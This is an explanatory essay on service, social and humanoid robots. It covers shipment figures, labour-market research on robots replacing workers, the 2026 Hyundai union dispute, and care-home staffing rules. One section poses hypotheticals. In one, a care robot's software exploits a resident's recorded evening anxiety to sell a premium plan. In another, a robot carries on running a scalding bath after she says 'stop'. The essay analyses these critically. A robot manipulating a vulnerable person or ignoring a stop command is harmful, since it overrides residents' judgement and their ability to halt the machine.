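# Social and service robots: the risks of replacing people or losing control, and the safeguards they call for

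## What social and service robots are, and what the question asks

A service robot is a machine that does useful tasks for people or equipment outside industrial automation, such as cleaning a supermarket floor or carrying linen through a hospital. A social robot has a physical body and interacts with people through speech, gesture, gaze or touch. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, usually with a head, two arms, and either legs or a wheeled base. Companies sell all of these today, mostly for narrow jobs, and a growing number run on general-purpose AI models of the kind behind chatbots. This has revived the old question of how people can benefit from such robots without becoming obsolete or losing control of them.

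### Three overlapping kinds of robot

The standard definition of a robot comes from the International Organization for Standardization, whose ISO 8373 calls it a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy". According to *World Robotics 2025*, the statistical yearbook of the industry's trade body (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025), the 2012 edition of the standard excluded industrial automation from the meaning of "service robot". The 2021 edition dropped the exclusion, so the definition now allows a service robot to work in a factory. The trade body still sorts robots by what they are for, which is closer to ordinary usage.

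A floor-scrubbing machine from the US manufacturer Tennant, which navigates shops using software from Brain Corp, is only a service robot. Paro, a furry Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal, is a social robot because it responds to stroking and voices. Care homes use it with people who have dementia. Digit, from the US company Agility Robotics, is a humanoid because it walks on two legs and has two arms, which it uses to move plastic bins around warehouses.

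The terms overlap because "service" describes a robot's purpose, "social" how it interacts with people, and "humanoid" its shape. Pepper, a wheeled robot with a head and arms that has led exercise sessions in care homes, fits all three descriptions. Paro does not have a human form, and Digit hardly converses. Müller and colleagues class companion robots as consumer service robots, which a layperson can set up and use safely without training, whereas professional service robots need a trained operator.

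Most service robots are household appliances. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), put 2025 sales at almost 34.2 million consumer robots and almost 250,000 professional ones. Nearly half of the professional robots moved goods. Humanoids, which get most of the attention, make up a very small share of either total.

### How a spoken request becomes a movement

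Suppose a care-home resident says to a robot, "Bring me some water for my pills."

The robot first has to detect the request and its surroundings in the room. Microphones pick up the speech, cameras record the scene (often with a distance sensor), and sensors in the joints and hands measure where the limbs are and how hard they are pressing.

A foundation model, which is a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, then interprets all this. It combines the words with the camera images to work out that the request is for drinking water, in a cup, for this person, on that bedside table. Earlier robots needed an engineer to list the commands and objects in advance. A foundation model can handle phrasings and kitchens that nobody listed, because its training data contained so many descriptions of similar scenes. It can also misread a request and still respond fluently, as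 chatbots do.

The robot then needs a plan. Some systems write out steps (go to the kitchen, find a clean cup, fill it, come back, put it down within reach) and match each step to a skill the robot already has. Others use a vision-language-action model, which turns images and words into short sequences of arm and hand positions, sometimes with no written plan in between. Both kinds of system have to keep revising because conditions can change during the task. For example, someone may shut the kitchen door.

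Motor control turns the plan into motion. Controllers compare each joint's actual position with its target and adjust the motors, typically hundreds of times a second, to keep the robot upright and the cup level. Large models are usually too slow for this, so a robot of this kind has a slow loop for meaning and a fast loop for movement. The fast loop can carry a cup steadily without detecting whether the water in it is cool or scalding.

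When the robot fails, a person may take over. In teleoperation, someone at a distance watches through the robot's cameras and moves its arms. The International Federation of Robotics describes most current uses of humanoids as specialised and often dependent on teleoperation. The practice is older in social robots, where researchers have often had a hidden person control the robot's replies, an arrangement they call "Wizard of Oz". A robot that seems helpful in a demonstration can therefore be controlled by a person elsewhere, and a stranger can see into someone's bedroom through the cameras of a teleoperated robot there.

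*What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) uses arithmetic to show why robots need backup. If a robot makes 10,000 movements a day and 99% of them go as intended, it makes 100 mistakes a day. Not all of those mistakes matter, but a hospital would need to know which ones do.

### How many humanoids there are

The market research company IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up 432% from a year earlier. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports from the same data that Chinese companies made 95% of the robots, and customers in China bought about 78%. AgiBot, of Shanghai, had 35% of the market with over 8,600 units, and Unitree shipped about 5,000.

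Shipments drop sharply below the top two companies. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026) lists about 1,000 units for Booster Robotics, 900 for UBTech and a few hundred each for five more Chinese firms. Figure AI, the only American company in the top ten, shipped dozens. The ten entries add up to roughly 17,300, which leaves some 7,700 robots to makers that, according to the ranking, each shipped fewer than Figure AI. Either there are very many tiny makers or the list omits some sellers, so the ranking is more reliable at the top than at the bottom.

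Counts for 2025 differ far more. IDC's figure is about 18,500 humanoids, and the International Federation of Robotics has about 7,000.

| Who counted | Period | Humanoids | What the count covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDC | 2025 | about 18,500 | all sizes |
| IDC | first half of 2026 | nearly 25,000 | all sizes, including small consumer models |
| International Federation of Robotics | 2025 | about 7,000 | taller than 140 cm, for commercial and professional use |

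Differences in scope probably explain most of the gap. IDC includes small humanoids, which are numerous. Of the roughly 5,200 humanoids it credited to AgiBot for 2025, only 1,300 were full-size (CGTN, 2026). AgiBot's smaller machines alone would account for about a third of the difference. The federation also excludes consumer and military humanoids, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026), though it does not require a humanoid to have legs.

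The federation's press release describes the 7,000 robots as intended for applications "beyond R&D and entertainment", but its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told reporters that research institutions and companies generating training data for AI models had bought many of them. Most likely, the federation classifies robots by the use their maker designed them for, regardless of what buyers do with them. If so, even 7,000 overstates the number at work.

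IDC's breakdown by buyer supports this. Research and education, shows and exhibitions, and government data-collection centres (where robots repeat tasks to produce training data) took 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% in 2025. The remainder grew from about 3,000 robots in the whole of 2025 to about 7,700 in six months. Not all of these robots are workers, and some are entering homes as companions before humanoids are useful as labour. The remainder includes trials in industry, retail and tourism, as well as small, cheap humanoids that Chinese makers sell online to households for children's education and companionship, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *IDC：今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近 2.5 万台同比增长 432.1%，中国独占 1.9 万台* (2026).

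### What the working ones do, and what forecasters expect

The humanoids with real jobs move things. Sellers (2026) collected the main cases in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*. Digit, made by Agility, has moved more than 100,000 bins at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. It also moved about 25,000 at sites of the parts maker Schaeffler, where Agility reports roughly 98% operational accuracy. At BMW's South Carolina plant, Figure AI's Figure 02 robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months before Figure retired them. BMW is now testing a different humanoid in Leipzig.

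These results are respectable but small. Each robot did one task in one controlled area, and Sellers points out that 100,000 bins is not much for a large distribution centre. Most of the performance figures come from companies that sell robots. Trying a humanoid can also cost more than the market averages suggest. IDC's figures imply about $29,600 per humanoid, but the many small models lower that average, and Agility charges employers about $500,000 to try Digit in their own operations. According to Bieller, carmakers' pilots use single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots.

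Forecasts differ. Gartner, another research firm, predicts that through 2028 fewer than 100 companies will take humanoids past the experimental stage, and fewer than 20 will put them into production in manufacturing or supply chains. It thinks wheeled, purpose-built machines will do better in busy warehouses for now. IDC expects annual shipments to exceed 750,000 by 2030, and has just raised that forecast by about half.

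The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. Gartner counts companies that make serious use of humanoids in two sectors, up to 2028. IDC counts all humanoids shipped in 2030, whoever buys them. Both could be right if laboratories, schools and households keep buying most of the robots. They would conflict only if IDC's growth had to come from factories and warehouses soon. In *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026), an analysis of new American import restrictions, IDC itself does not expect US makers to reach mass production until the end of 2028. The International Federation of Robotics sees no mass adoption in factories or private homes in the near or medium term.

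Elon Musk told investors in October 2026 that Tesla would need at least a year to reach production of 20,000 Optimus humanoids a week. At that rate, Tesla alone would make over a million a year, well above IDC's forecast for the whole world in 2030. Tesla had only just begun building Optimus on a production line, so its target is weak evidence about how many robots people will meet.

### An old worry

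People have feared robots for as long as the word has existed. The Czech writer Karel Čapek took "robot" from a Czech term for forced labour and used it in his play *R.U.R.* ("Rossum's Universal Robots"), written in 1920, when assembly lines were transforming industry. In the play, a company sells artificial workers so cheap and capable that people no longer need to work. People also stop having children. The robots revolt only after this, and they spare one man, a builder, because he still works with his hands.

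In Čapek's play, robots replace people before they revolt, though people mostly remember the revolt. By the time the robots turn on their makers, there is not much left for people to do. Isaac Asimov's stories of the 1940s shifted attention to whether someone could write rules of conduct into the machine, and how such rules might go wrong. Both concerns, replacement and control, remain in the present debate, and people often mix them in a single sentence about robots "taking over".

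### Five claims inside one question

"Obsolete" can mean that a person loses a job, or that they lose the company of other people. "Losing control" can mean that a machine steers someone's choices, that nobody can stop a machine when it goes wrong, or that people collectively lose their say over how their society runs. Any one of these five claims could be true without the others.

All five can still arise from the same robot. Rachman, Lemon and Brady imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids fetch water, make beds and carry laundry, and the staff finally have time to sit with the residents. Suppose the robots work that well.

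The home may then need only four care assistants on a shift that used to need six. Two people would lose their jobs even though nothing had malfunctioned. Whether that happens across whole economies depends on what else employers hire people to do.

Whether the residents see more of the remaining four is a separate question. An assistant talks to residents while she makes their beds, and for some of them that may be the longest conversation of the day. The robot frees her time, and the manager decides whether she spends it with residents or the home cuts those hours from the budget. The home could even keep every assistant and still leave its residents lonelier, if it moved the staff to paperwork.

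Suppose the robot can talk, and over some months its software has recorded that one resident is anxious around eight in the evening. Its supplier sells a premium companionship plan, and the robot brings up the plan at eight. This is undue influence, which works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, usually for someone else's benefit. A reminder that the doctor wants her to take her pills with food is also influence, but it gives her a reason that she can weigh and reject. One rough check is whether the method would still work if she could see exactly how it worked. Influence can be undue even when it benefits the person, as when a robot tricks a resident into taking medicine she has refused. When a resident has dementia, it can be very hard to tell help from undue influence.

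The fourth claim does not depend on the robot being intelligent. Suppose the robot is running a bath, the water is too hot, and the resident says "stop". The microphones don't pick up the word over the noise of the tap, and the stop button is on the robot's back, out of her reach. A much simpler machine could fail her in the same way. A robot with more capable software could also detect the word but carry on because its model misinterpreted what she meant.

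A society might lose some of its collective say if thousands of care homes depend on a handful of robot suppliers, though a single home could not have that effect. Care staff can strike, refuse an instruction or call an inspector, but once robots do most of the work, few people left in the building can do any of that. A supplier could change the evening routine in every home it serves with one software update. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis applies this idea more broadly. It holds that people lose influence step by step as machines replace them in the roles that gave them influence, even if no robot disobeys anyone.

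These harms call for different remedies. A stop button within reach may protect the resident in the bath, but it doesn't help the assistant who lost her job, who might need a retraining grant instead. The evidence for the harms also differs. Economists can look for job losses in employment records, and engineers can test whether a robot stops, but the claim about collective influence still rests mostly on argument.

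## How robots replace workers and how they assist them

Robots take over tasks, and most jobs consist of many tasks. A care assistant lifts and washes residents, makes beds, carries laundry, writes up records and notices when a resident has stopped eating. A robot that makes the beds changes her job without eliminating it. Whether the home keeps employing her depends on how much work the robot leaves for people and whether new work appears.

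### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists mostly use a task model to analyse how robots replace and assist workers. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) models the making of any product as a row of tasks that must be done in fixed proportions. Robots can do the tasks up to some point along the row, and only people can do the rest. As robots improve, they can do tasks further along the row.

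The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when robots become able to do more tasks. If the share of tasks they can do rises from 20% to 30%, people are left with 70 of every 100 tasks instead of 80, so the same output needs 12.5% less labour. If θ is the share of tasks that robots can do and dθ is the increase in that share, the effect is dθ/(1 − θ). The more tasks robots already do, the larger the percentage fall in demand for labour from each additional one.

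Automation also cuts costs. Customers buy more of the cheaper product or spend the savings elsewhere, and either way demand rises for the tasks that people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. In an earlier paper they describe a further one, the reinstatement effect, which comes from new tasks that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that new tasks always raise the demand for labour, whereas automation can push it either way. Put together:

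change in labour demand = productivity effect + reinstatement effect − displacement effect

The net effect of automation on demand for labor can be negative. From US industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo infer that displacement sped up over the three decades before their 2019 paper, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly. They think these changes explain the slower growth of employment. They did not observe individual workers' tasks, so their estimates of each effect depend on the accuracy of their model.

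The model also implies that a robot barely cheaper than a worker is worse for labour demand than one that is far cheaper. An employer has a reason to adopt a robot as soon as it does the work for slightly less than a person would. For a given set of tasks, the displacement effect is the same whether the saving is 2% or 50%, but the productivity effect grows in proportion to the saving because a larger saving leaves more money to spend.

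### The same robot in two care homes

This example uses invented numbers for the care home in the previous section. Six assistants look after 30 residents on a shift. If a robot takes over a third of their work, the home needs four assistants for the same residents.

If the home is full and has no money to expand, it cuts two jobs. But if it has empty beds and a waiting list, the robot may lower the cost per resident enough for the home to open those beds. With 45 residents, it needs six assistants again. If it also hires someone to run evening activities, which nobody had time for before, it employs seven people.

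| | Home that cannot expand | Home with empty beds and a waiting list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistants before the robot | 6 | 6 |
| Displacement effect | −2 | −2 |
| Productivity effect | 0 | +2 (45 residents instead of 30) |
| Reinstatement effect | 0 | +1 (evening activities) |
| Staff after the robot | 4 | 7 |

The expanding home had to grow by half to get back to six assistants. In general, if a robot takes a share s of the labour in each unit of output, output has to rise by s/(1 − s) to keep employment unchanged. The required rise is about 11% if the robot takes a tenth of the work, and 100% if it takes half.

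Few care homes could grow that much. Most of the offsetting jobs would have to come from elsewhere, for example from shops that hire more staff because families pay lower care fees and spend the savings there. A single employer's records would not show these jobs, so economists have compared whole regions.

### Industrial robots in the United States and Germany

Acemoglu and Restrepo studied US commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, from 1990 to 2007. Robot data were available by industry but not by place, so they estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries. Areas with many car factories scored high because carmakers had 38% of all the robots. A slump in an American industry could have changed both its robot purchases and its employment. To get around this, they used robot adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting robots,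 which should reflect better technology rather than slumps in American industries.

Over roughly this period, the United States added about one robot per thousand workers. In the average area, the share of people in work fell by 0.39 percentage points and wages fell by 0.77%, compared with an area that had no exposure to robots. The fall in employment amounts to about six jobs per robot. The losses extend beyond the workers robots replace, because laid-off factory workers spend less locally. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found losses in construction, retail and personal services.

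Other areas gained a little from cheaper goods and from the profits. After allowing for these gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate a national loss of about 0.2 percentage points of employment, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and 0.42% of wages.

The local estimate is fairly convincing. Areas that later got more robots had not been doing worse between 1970 and 1990, and the car industry alone does not explain the result. Other machinery and computers were not associated with similar losses, which fits the idea that the losses come from replacing people at tasks rather than from investment in general. The national figure is less certain because it depends on a model of how areas trade with each other.

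Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the same method to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014 but found an effect on total employment close to zero. Germany was adding robots much faster, at about 4.6 per thousand workers in the average region over the twenty years. Manufacturing lost about 1.7 jobs per robot, while the rest of the economy gained about 2.

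The margins of error are wide. Dauth and colleagues calculate them in two ways, and under the stricter method, neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain elsewhere is statistically significant once all their controls are included. But even the wider margin limits any loss in total jobs to about four per robot, fewer than the six in American areas.

German workers who already had factory jobs mostly kept them. In regions more exposed to robots, they were more likely to stay at their original plant, where employers moved them to other tasks that often paid better. The jobs lost to robots were largely ones that young people would otherwise have taken. Young people started in services instead, and more of them chose university over vocational training, so Dauth and colleagues think they may even end up better off.

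Workers who had to leave their plant got worse jobs, earned less and did not easily recover. Average earnings hardly changed, but that average combines these workers with those who stayed and got better jobs.

Dauth and colleagues note that Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who compared industries across countries, also found no effect on total employment. But according to Acemoglu and Restrepo, the same study found that robots raised wages overall while reducing the employment of low-skilled workers. Robots can therefore do a lot of harm to particular people even when total employment doesn't fall.

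### Care robots in Japanese nursing homes

These robots mostly worked in factories, many of them building cars. Evidence on service robots is scarcer, but for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) surveyed Japanese nursing homes in early 2020 and again in 2022, asking what robots each home had, what tasks the robots did, and who worked there. Monitoring robots give staff real-time information about residents. Transfer robots help staff lift and reposition residents, and mobility robots help residents with daily physical activities.

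Homes with 10% more robots had 0.24% more employees, according to a research brief by Lee and his co-authors for the Cato Institute, an American think tank. The link was strongest for monitoring robots. The average home had 7.7 of these in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 1.2 more caregivers or nurses, or roughly one person for every six added robots. This gain is small, but it is in the opposite direction to the American result.

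Staff also quit less often in homes that adopted more robots. Robots did a larger share of the tasks, and caregivers put more of their effort into what Lee and colleagues call "human touch" tasks. This is what the task model predicts when demand for care is high. Homes with more monitoring and transfer robots had more residents, higher revenue and longer waiting lists.

Care seems to have improved on several measures. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), a summary from another American think tank, reports 26% fewer pressure ulcers and 7% fewer falls at night. Lee and colleagues also found less use of restraints. But a favourable average for care robots can hide a type that makes things worse. Mobility robots were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to move around more with a machine they were not used to.

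Most of the extra staff were on nonregular contracts, which are often part-time and come with fewer benefits, and ITIF reports a 3% fall in full-time care workers. A headcount could therefore make nursing-home staffing look better than the change in working hours would. For example, a home that replaces two full-time assistants with three part-timers has more employees but may provide fewer hours of care. Dauth and colleagues, by contrast, counted each part-time job as half a job.

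Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a well-run home might both buy robots and keep its staff. To address this, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, compared homes across regions of Japan, some of which subsidized robots more generously than others. If the extra robots these subsidies gave some homes had nothing to do with how well the homes were run, this comparison can isolate the effect of the robots. They found that robots made it easier to keep staff and increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts.

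This is better evidence than the surveys alone, but it would mislead if the regions with generous robot subsidies also helped homes recruit in other ways. It also reduces the worry that homes with robots attract staff from homes without them, because a nurse who moves between two homes in the same region leaves the regional total unchanged. Homes could still be hiring nurses away from hospitals, though.

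Stanford's Shorenstein APARC announced the study under the title *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, which overstates the finding. Eggleston and colleagues conclude that robots "do not necessarily harm workers or care quality". Their caution is warranted because the study found more flexible contracts and fewer full-time care workers.

### Why robots cost jobs in some places and not in others

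The shortage of care workers probably explains much of the difference between robots' effects in nursing homes and in American factory towns. Robots in the factory towns often took over work that people were doing, whereas a robot in a nursing home that cannot recruit may do work that nobody is available to do.

If the home with six posts can fill only four, a robot that does a third of the work brings the load down to what four people can manage. Nobody loses a job, and the staff are less exhausted and less likely to leave. But the home no longer needs to fill the two vacancies, which removes some of the pressure to raise pay, so the robot can help overworked staff and still hold back their wages. Lee and his co-authors point out in the Cato brief that caregiving pays less than many service jobs that need no extensive skills. Part of the reason for the shortage of caregivers may be that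 too few people are willing to do hard work at that wage.

Shortages of this kind may spread. The same brief reports that as many as 18 of the 36 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, will have shrinking populations by 2055. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the faster adoption of robots in parts of Europe largely to faster ageing. But a country can be short of carers and still have plenty of warehouse workers, so an ageing population does not protect all workers from being replaced by robots.

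Whether a robot replaces workers also depends on its type. A welding robot does the welding itself, whereas a monitoring robot alerts staff that a resident is getting out of bed, and a person still has to go and help her. The monitoring robot makes caregivers' time more useful without taking over the hands-on care. But a manager could use the same information to assign each caregiver more residents, and a home without a waiting list would then need fewer caregivers.

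Labour-market institutions probably explain part of the gap between Germany and the United States. Dauth and colleagues found displacement about half as large as the American estimate, mostly in regions with weak unions. Employers have a reason to move workers to other tasks when dismissing them is expensive. Still, regions with strong unions differ from others in many ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

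Germany also exports a lot of cars, and the gains outside manufacturing came mainly from robots in the car industry. Cheaper production could increase sales abroad, just as the care home with a waiting list could fill its beds. An industry whose customers already have all they want would benefit much less.

### Why humanoids could be different

Nearly all of this evidence concerns robots that do one thing. Industrial robots count as "multipurpose" because engineers can reprogram them, but in practice a welding robot keeps welding until someone pays to have it reprogrammed. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about two-thirds of the cost of an industrial robot goes to specialists who install, program and maintain it. The care robots in Japan also had narrow functions.

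Companies building humanoids on foundation models hope to eliminate much of this engineering. If a robot could learn a new task from a few demonstrations, employers could automate work that is too varied or infrequent to justify a custom installation. Displacement could then reach many industries at once, including those that took in workers last time. In Germany, most of the offsetting jobs appeared in business services, which include information technology, security and cleaning, and companies already sell cleaning robots.

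This could make the German result a poor guide to the future, but today's humanoids do not yet provide evidence either way. The performance figures Sellers collected from warehouses and factories are counts of bins and metal parts, not jobs. BMW describes its humanoids as a supplement to its existing automation. Tesla expects to start selling its Optimus humanoid to other companies around the end of 2027, first for industrial, dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock work.

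### When a humanoid would pay for itself

An employer deciding whether to buy a humanoid will compare its price with the wages it saves. The payback period is the price divided by the yearly saving.

The wages in this example come from the largest union at the carmaker Hyundai, which opposes humanoids on production lines without its agreement. Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai union moves to block humanoid robots on production lines* that the union assumed average pay of about $68,000 a year and three workers to cover one post around the clock, which makes about $204,000 a year. The robot's price is assumed to be $320,000, but only as an illustration, since real prices vary enormously.

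If the robot matches a person's output, it pays for itself in about 1.6 years. If it works at half a person's speed, it replaces only one and a half workers and takes 3.1 years to pay for itself. Maintenance and supervision can change these times a great deal, though the union argued that maintenance is a robot's only cost after purchase. The table assumes annual upkeep of 15% of the purchase price.

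| Assumptions | Yearly saving | Payback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three shifts, equal output, no upkeep | $204,000 | 1.6 years |
| Three shifts, half output, no upkeep | $102,000 | 3.1 years |
| Three shifts, half output, $48,000 upkeep | $54,000 | 5.9 years |
| As above, plus half of one worker's time to supervise | $20,000 | 16 years |
| One shift, equal output, no upkeep | $68,000 | 4.7 years |

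These figures leave out employers' other costs, such as pensions and insurance. Including them would shorten the payback periods. The figures are also based on pay at a large carmaker. With wages half as high, every payback period in the table would at least double, and the robot with a supervisor would never pay for itself if the supervisor's pay were also halved.

Current deployments fall short of the optimistic row. To save three wages, the robot has to do everything that three people did at that post, but today's working humanoids each do a single task. If a robot takes over 40% of the work on each of three shifts, the employer may still need a person on every shift, and would then save no wages unless it could rearrange the remaining work.

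The robot also has to work without much help. If the 2% shortfall in Digit's accuracy at Schaeffler consisted of mistakes that a person had to fix, someone would have stepped in about 500 times over the 25,000 bins. Whether this matters depends on how long each fix took and whether someone had to stay nearby in case they were needed.

The robot also has to last long enough to earn back its price. Even at the full saving of $204,000 a year, a $320,000 robot retired after 11 months, as Figure's were at BMW, would earn back only about 58% of that. Figure's robots were early models in a trial, and later ones may last longer, but a long working life isn't a safe assumption while the maker keeps replacing its robots with better versions.

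Installation could also cost more than the robot itself. If the two-thirds figure for industrial robots applied to humanoids, and the $320,000 bought only the machine, the full cost would be $960,000 and the best-case payback period would rise to 4.7 years. Foundation models might lower the cost of installation, but Agility's trial fee for Digit, which is higher than the price assumed here, suggests that getting a humanoid to work at a new site is still expensive.

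Humanoids' limited ability is probably a bigger obstacle than their purchase price. IDC's figures imply an average price of about $29,600. At that price, a humanoid that could replace three Hyundai workers would pay for itself in under two months, and factories would be buying as many as they could get. Small models pull the average down, but only a small share of humanoids go into real work, which suggests that they cannot yet do it well enough. Abdil Tunca, an analyst at Gartner, calls the technology "immature" and far less versatile and cost-effective than people expect.

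If poor reliability is what holds humanoids back, employers could start buying them quite suddenly once it improves, because cheap ones already exist. The more expensive models might instead become worth buying only gradually, and save employers little money. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, such small savings are worse for workers, because the robots would take over tasks without making anything much cheaper.

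## Policies that protect workers when robots arrive

In January 2026, the South Korean carmaker Hyundai Motor presented Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its American subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and announced plans to use it in car factories. The company's largest union responded that "not a single robot can enter the production floor" without an agreement between labour and management, as Lee reported. The union demanded a veto and went on strike for a total of 60 hours in July and August, but then accepted a deal that did not include a veto.

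### The Hyundai dispute

The union's demand had some basis in existing rules. According to 경향신문's *현대차 노조 “노사합의 없이 로봇 ‘아틀라스’ 투입 용납 못해”* (2026), Hyundai's collective agreement requires the company and the union to decide jointly on matters that affect employment. But the two sides could easily disagree about whether a robot affects employment before anyone has lost a job to it.

In June, more than 86% of the Hyundai Motor union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, reported that the union wanted explicit assurances that new technology would not cause job losses or worse conditions, and a full monthly salary so that pay would not fall if robots reduced working hours. However, NDTV Profit's *Hyundai Motor Workers Strike Over Bonuses, Robot Job Security* describes the main obstacle in the dispute as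 the union's demand for a bonus worth 30% of the previous year's net profit. Hyundai planned to use the Atlas humanoid robot first in the US state of Georgia, from 2028, and had disclosed no plans for humanoids at its Korean plants.

The strikes cost Hyundai over 1 trillion won in lost sales according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, but over 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) according to an industry estimate in Korea JoongAng Daily, from about 55,200 cars that were not built. The estimates may differ because they count the hours differently. The day and evening shifts each struck for 60 hours, which stopped production for 120 hours. Before the strikes, industry sources expected each hour to cost 18.7 billion won, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor workers to begin 3-day partial strike*. That comes to 1.1 trillion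 won for 60 hours and 2.2 trillion for 120.

The higher estimate is probably closer. The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor begins three-day strike after wage talks fail* cites an expected loss of 200 billion won from three days in July when each shift stopped for two hours. That is about 17 billion won per hour lost by one shift, or 2 trillion won for 120 such hours. However, lost sales are not the same as lost profits, and Hyundai may be able to build some of the missing cars later.

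The two sides reached a tentative deal on 25 August, four days after the union's first full-day strike in a decade.

| What the union wanted | What the deal contains |
| --- | --- |
| No robots on production lines without its agreement | Hyundai shares information on new technology, and both sides respond jointly to the changes it brings |
| Guaranteed employment | 500 new production workers: 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028 |
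| A full monthly salary | Longer-term talks on raising the fixed part of monthly pay |
| A bonus of 30% of net profit | A bonus of 400% of monthly base pay plus 12.7 million won, and 15 company shares |
| Retirement at 65 instead of 60 | Later retirement if the law changes |

Members approved the deal on 31 August. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal*, 61.5% of voters were in favour on a turnout of 78.6%, so slightly under half of all members backed it. The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor’s South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026) reports that the two sides will discuss employment again when Hyundai starts new businesses. None of these terms lets the union block robots, although it may still be able to argue that the older clause on joint decisions does.

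The 500 hires protect fewer jobs than they seem to. More than 2,000 production workers retire from Hyundai every year, according to 권 and 황 (2026) in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*. If that continues, over 4,000 will leave in two years while 500 arrive, and Hyundai could shrink its workforce by about 3,500 without dismissing anyone. The current members would keep their jobs, but fewer young people would be hired, much as happened in German factories.

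### A right to know and a right to refuse

The Hyundai deal is a form of consultation, in which an employer must inform workers and listen to them but can go ahead without their agreement. A right of consent would let workers refuse. Consultation can still be useful, because a union that learns two years ahead which line will get robots can bargain over transfers and training while the company still needs its members to build cars.

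Workers with a right of consent can bargain with it, so the right does not necessarily keep robots out. The union could agree to Atlas in return for guaranteed jobs or a share of the savings. Workers have the most leverage when a robot would save the company a lot, because there is more to share.

Most evidence on how much influence workers can have before employers stop investing comes from Germany. *Labor in the Boardroom*, by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021), used a 1994 reform that ended workers' right to elect a third of the supervisory board in newly founded stock companies, while older companies had to keep the arrangement. Companies with worker directors invested more, if anything, and paid about the same wages. This is reassuring about shared decisions, but it doesn't show how a worker veto would affect investment, since a third of the seats is too few to block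 a decision.

The main objection to consent rights is that the employer can install the robots elsewhere. *현대차 노조 “노사 합의 없인 아틀라스 1대도 안 된다”* (백, 2026) reports the union's complaint that two Korean plants are already short of work because production has moved to Georgia. Three weeks after the union approved the deal, Hyundai announced the opening of a training centre for Atlas at the Georgia site. It plans to use about 25,000 of the robots across Hyundai and Kia factories worldwide (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*). A veto in Korea would not stop Hyundai from installing robots in Georgia, and it might give the company another reason to expand there.

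Consent rights should therefore work best where employers cannot relocate the jobs. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have a contract that bars fully automated terminals, and a shipping company cannot unload New York's imports in another country. Care homes are just as hard to move, but their staff are often poorly organised, and a strike by carers harms residents before it harms the owner.

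### Minimum human staffing in care

Where a union is weak, the law can give workers some of the protection it cannot. A staffing minimum requires a care home to have a certain number of staff per resident, whatever machines it owns. In the earlier example, six assistants look after 30 residents and a robot reduces the need to four. If the law required one assistant for every six residents, the home would have to keep five.

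Japan requires most residential care homes to have one care worker or nurse for every three residents. In 2024 it lowered the requirement by a tenth for certain private homes that use monitoring devices and can show, after a trial, that neither care nor working conditions have suffered. Such a reduction lets homes save some labour with robots while the government still limits how much.

Staffing minimums lead nursing homes to employ more nurses and aides. Min Chen and David Grabowski (2015), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, studied rules in California and Ohio. Nursing hours rose by about 5%, and inspectors found fewer severe failings. But homes met the rules with less qualified staff and cut workers the rules did not count. Robots could make this worse, since a home might meet the nursing minimum while using robots to replace cleaners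 and kitchen workers, who also talk to residents.

A staffing minimum also doesn't help if homes cannot hire enough workers to meet it. In 2024 the US government adopted a national requirement of 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day. Nursing homes protested that they could not find the workers. A federal court struck down the main requirements in 2025, and Congress then blocked enforcement until 2034. A home that cannot meet a strict minimum may have to close beds, which leaves some people with no care.

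### When slowing robots does harm

The same shortage is the best argument against policies that delay care robots. Japan's health ministry estimates that the country will need about 2.7 million care workers in 2040, roughly 570,000 more than it had in 2022. If nobody is available to lift a resident, a tax on robots that can lift her doesn't protect anyone's job. The resident waits, or a tired caregiver lifts her alone and injures his own back. Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots found it easier to keep staff, so delay could make the shortage worse.

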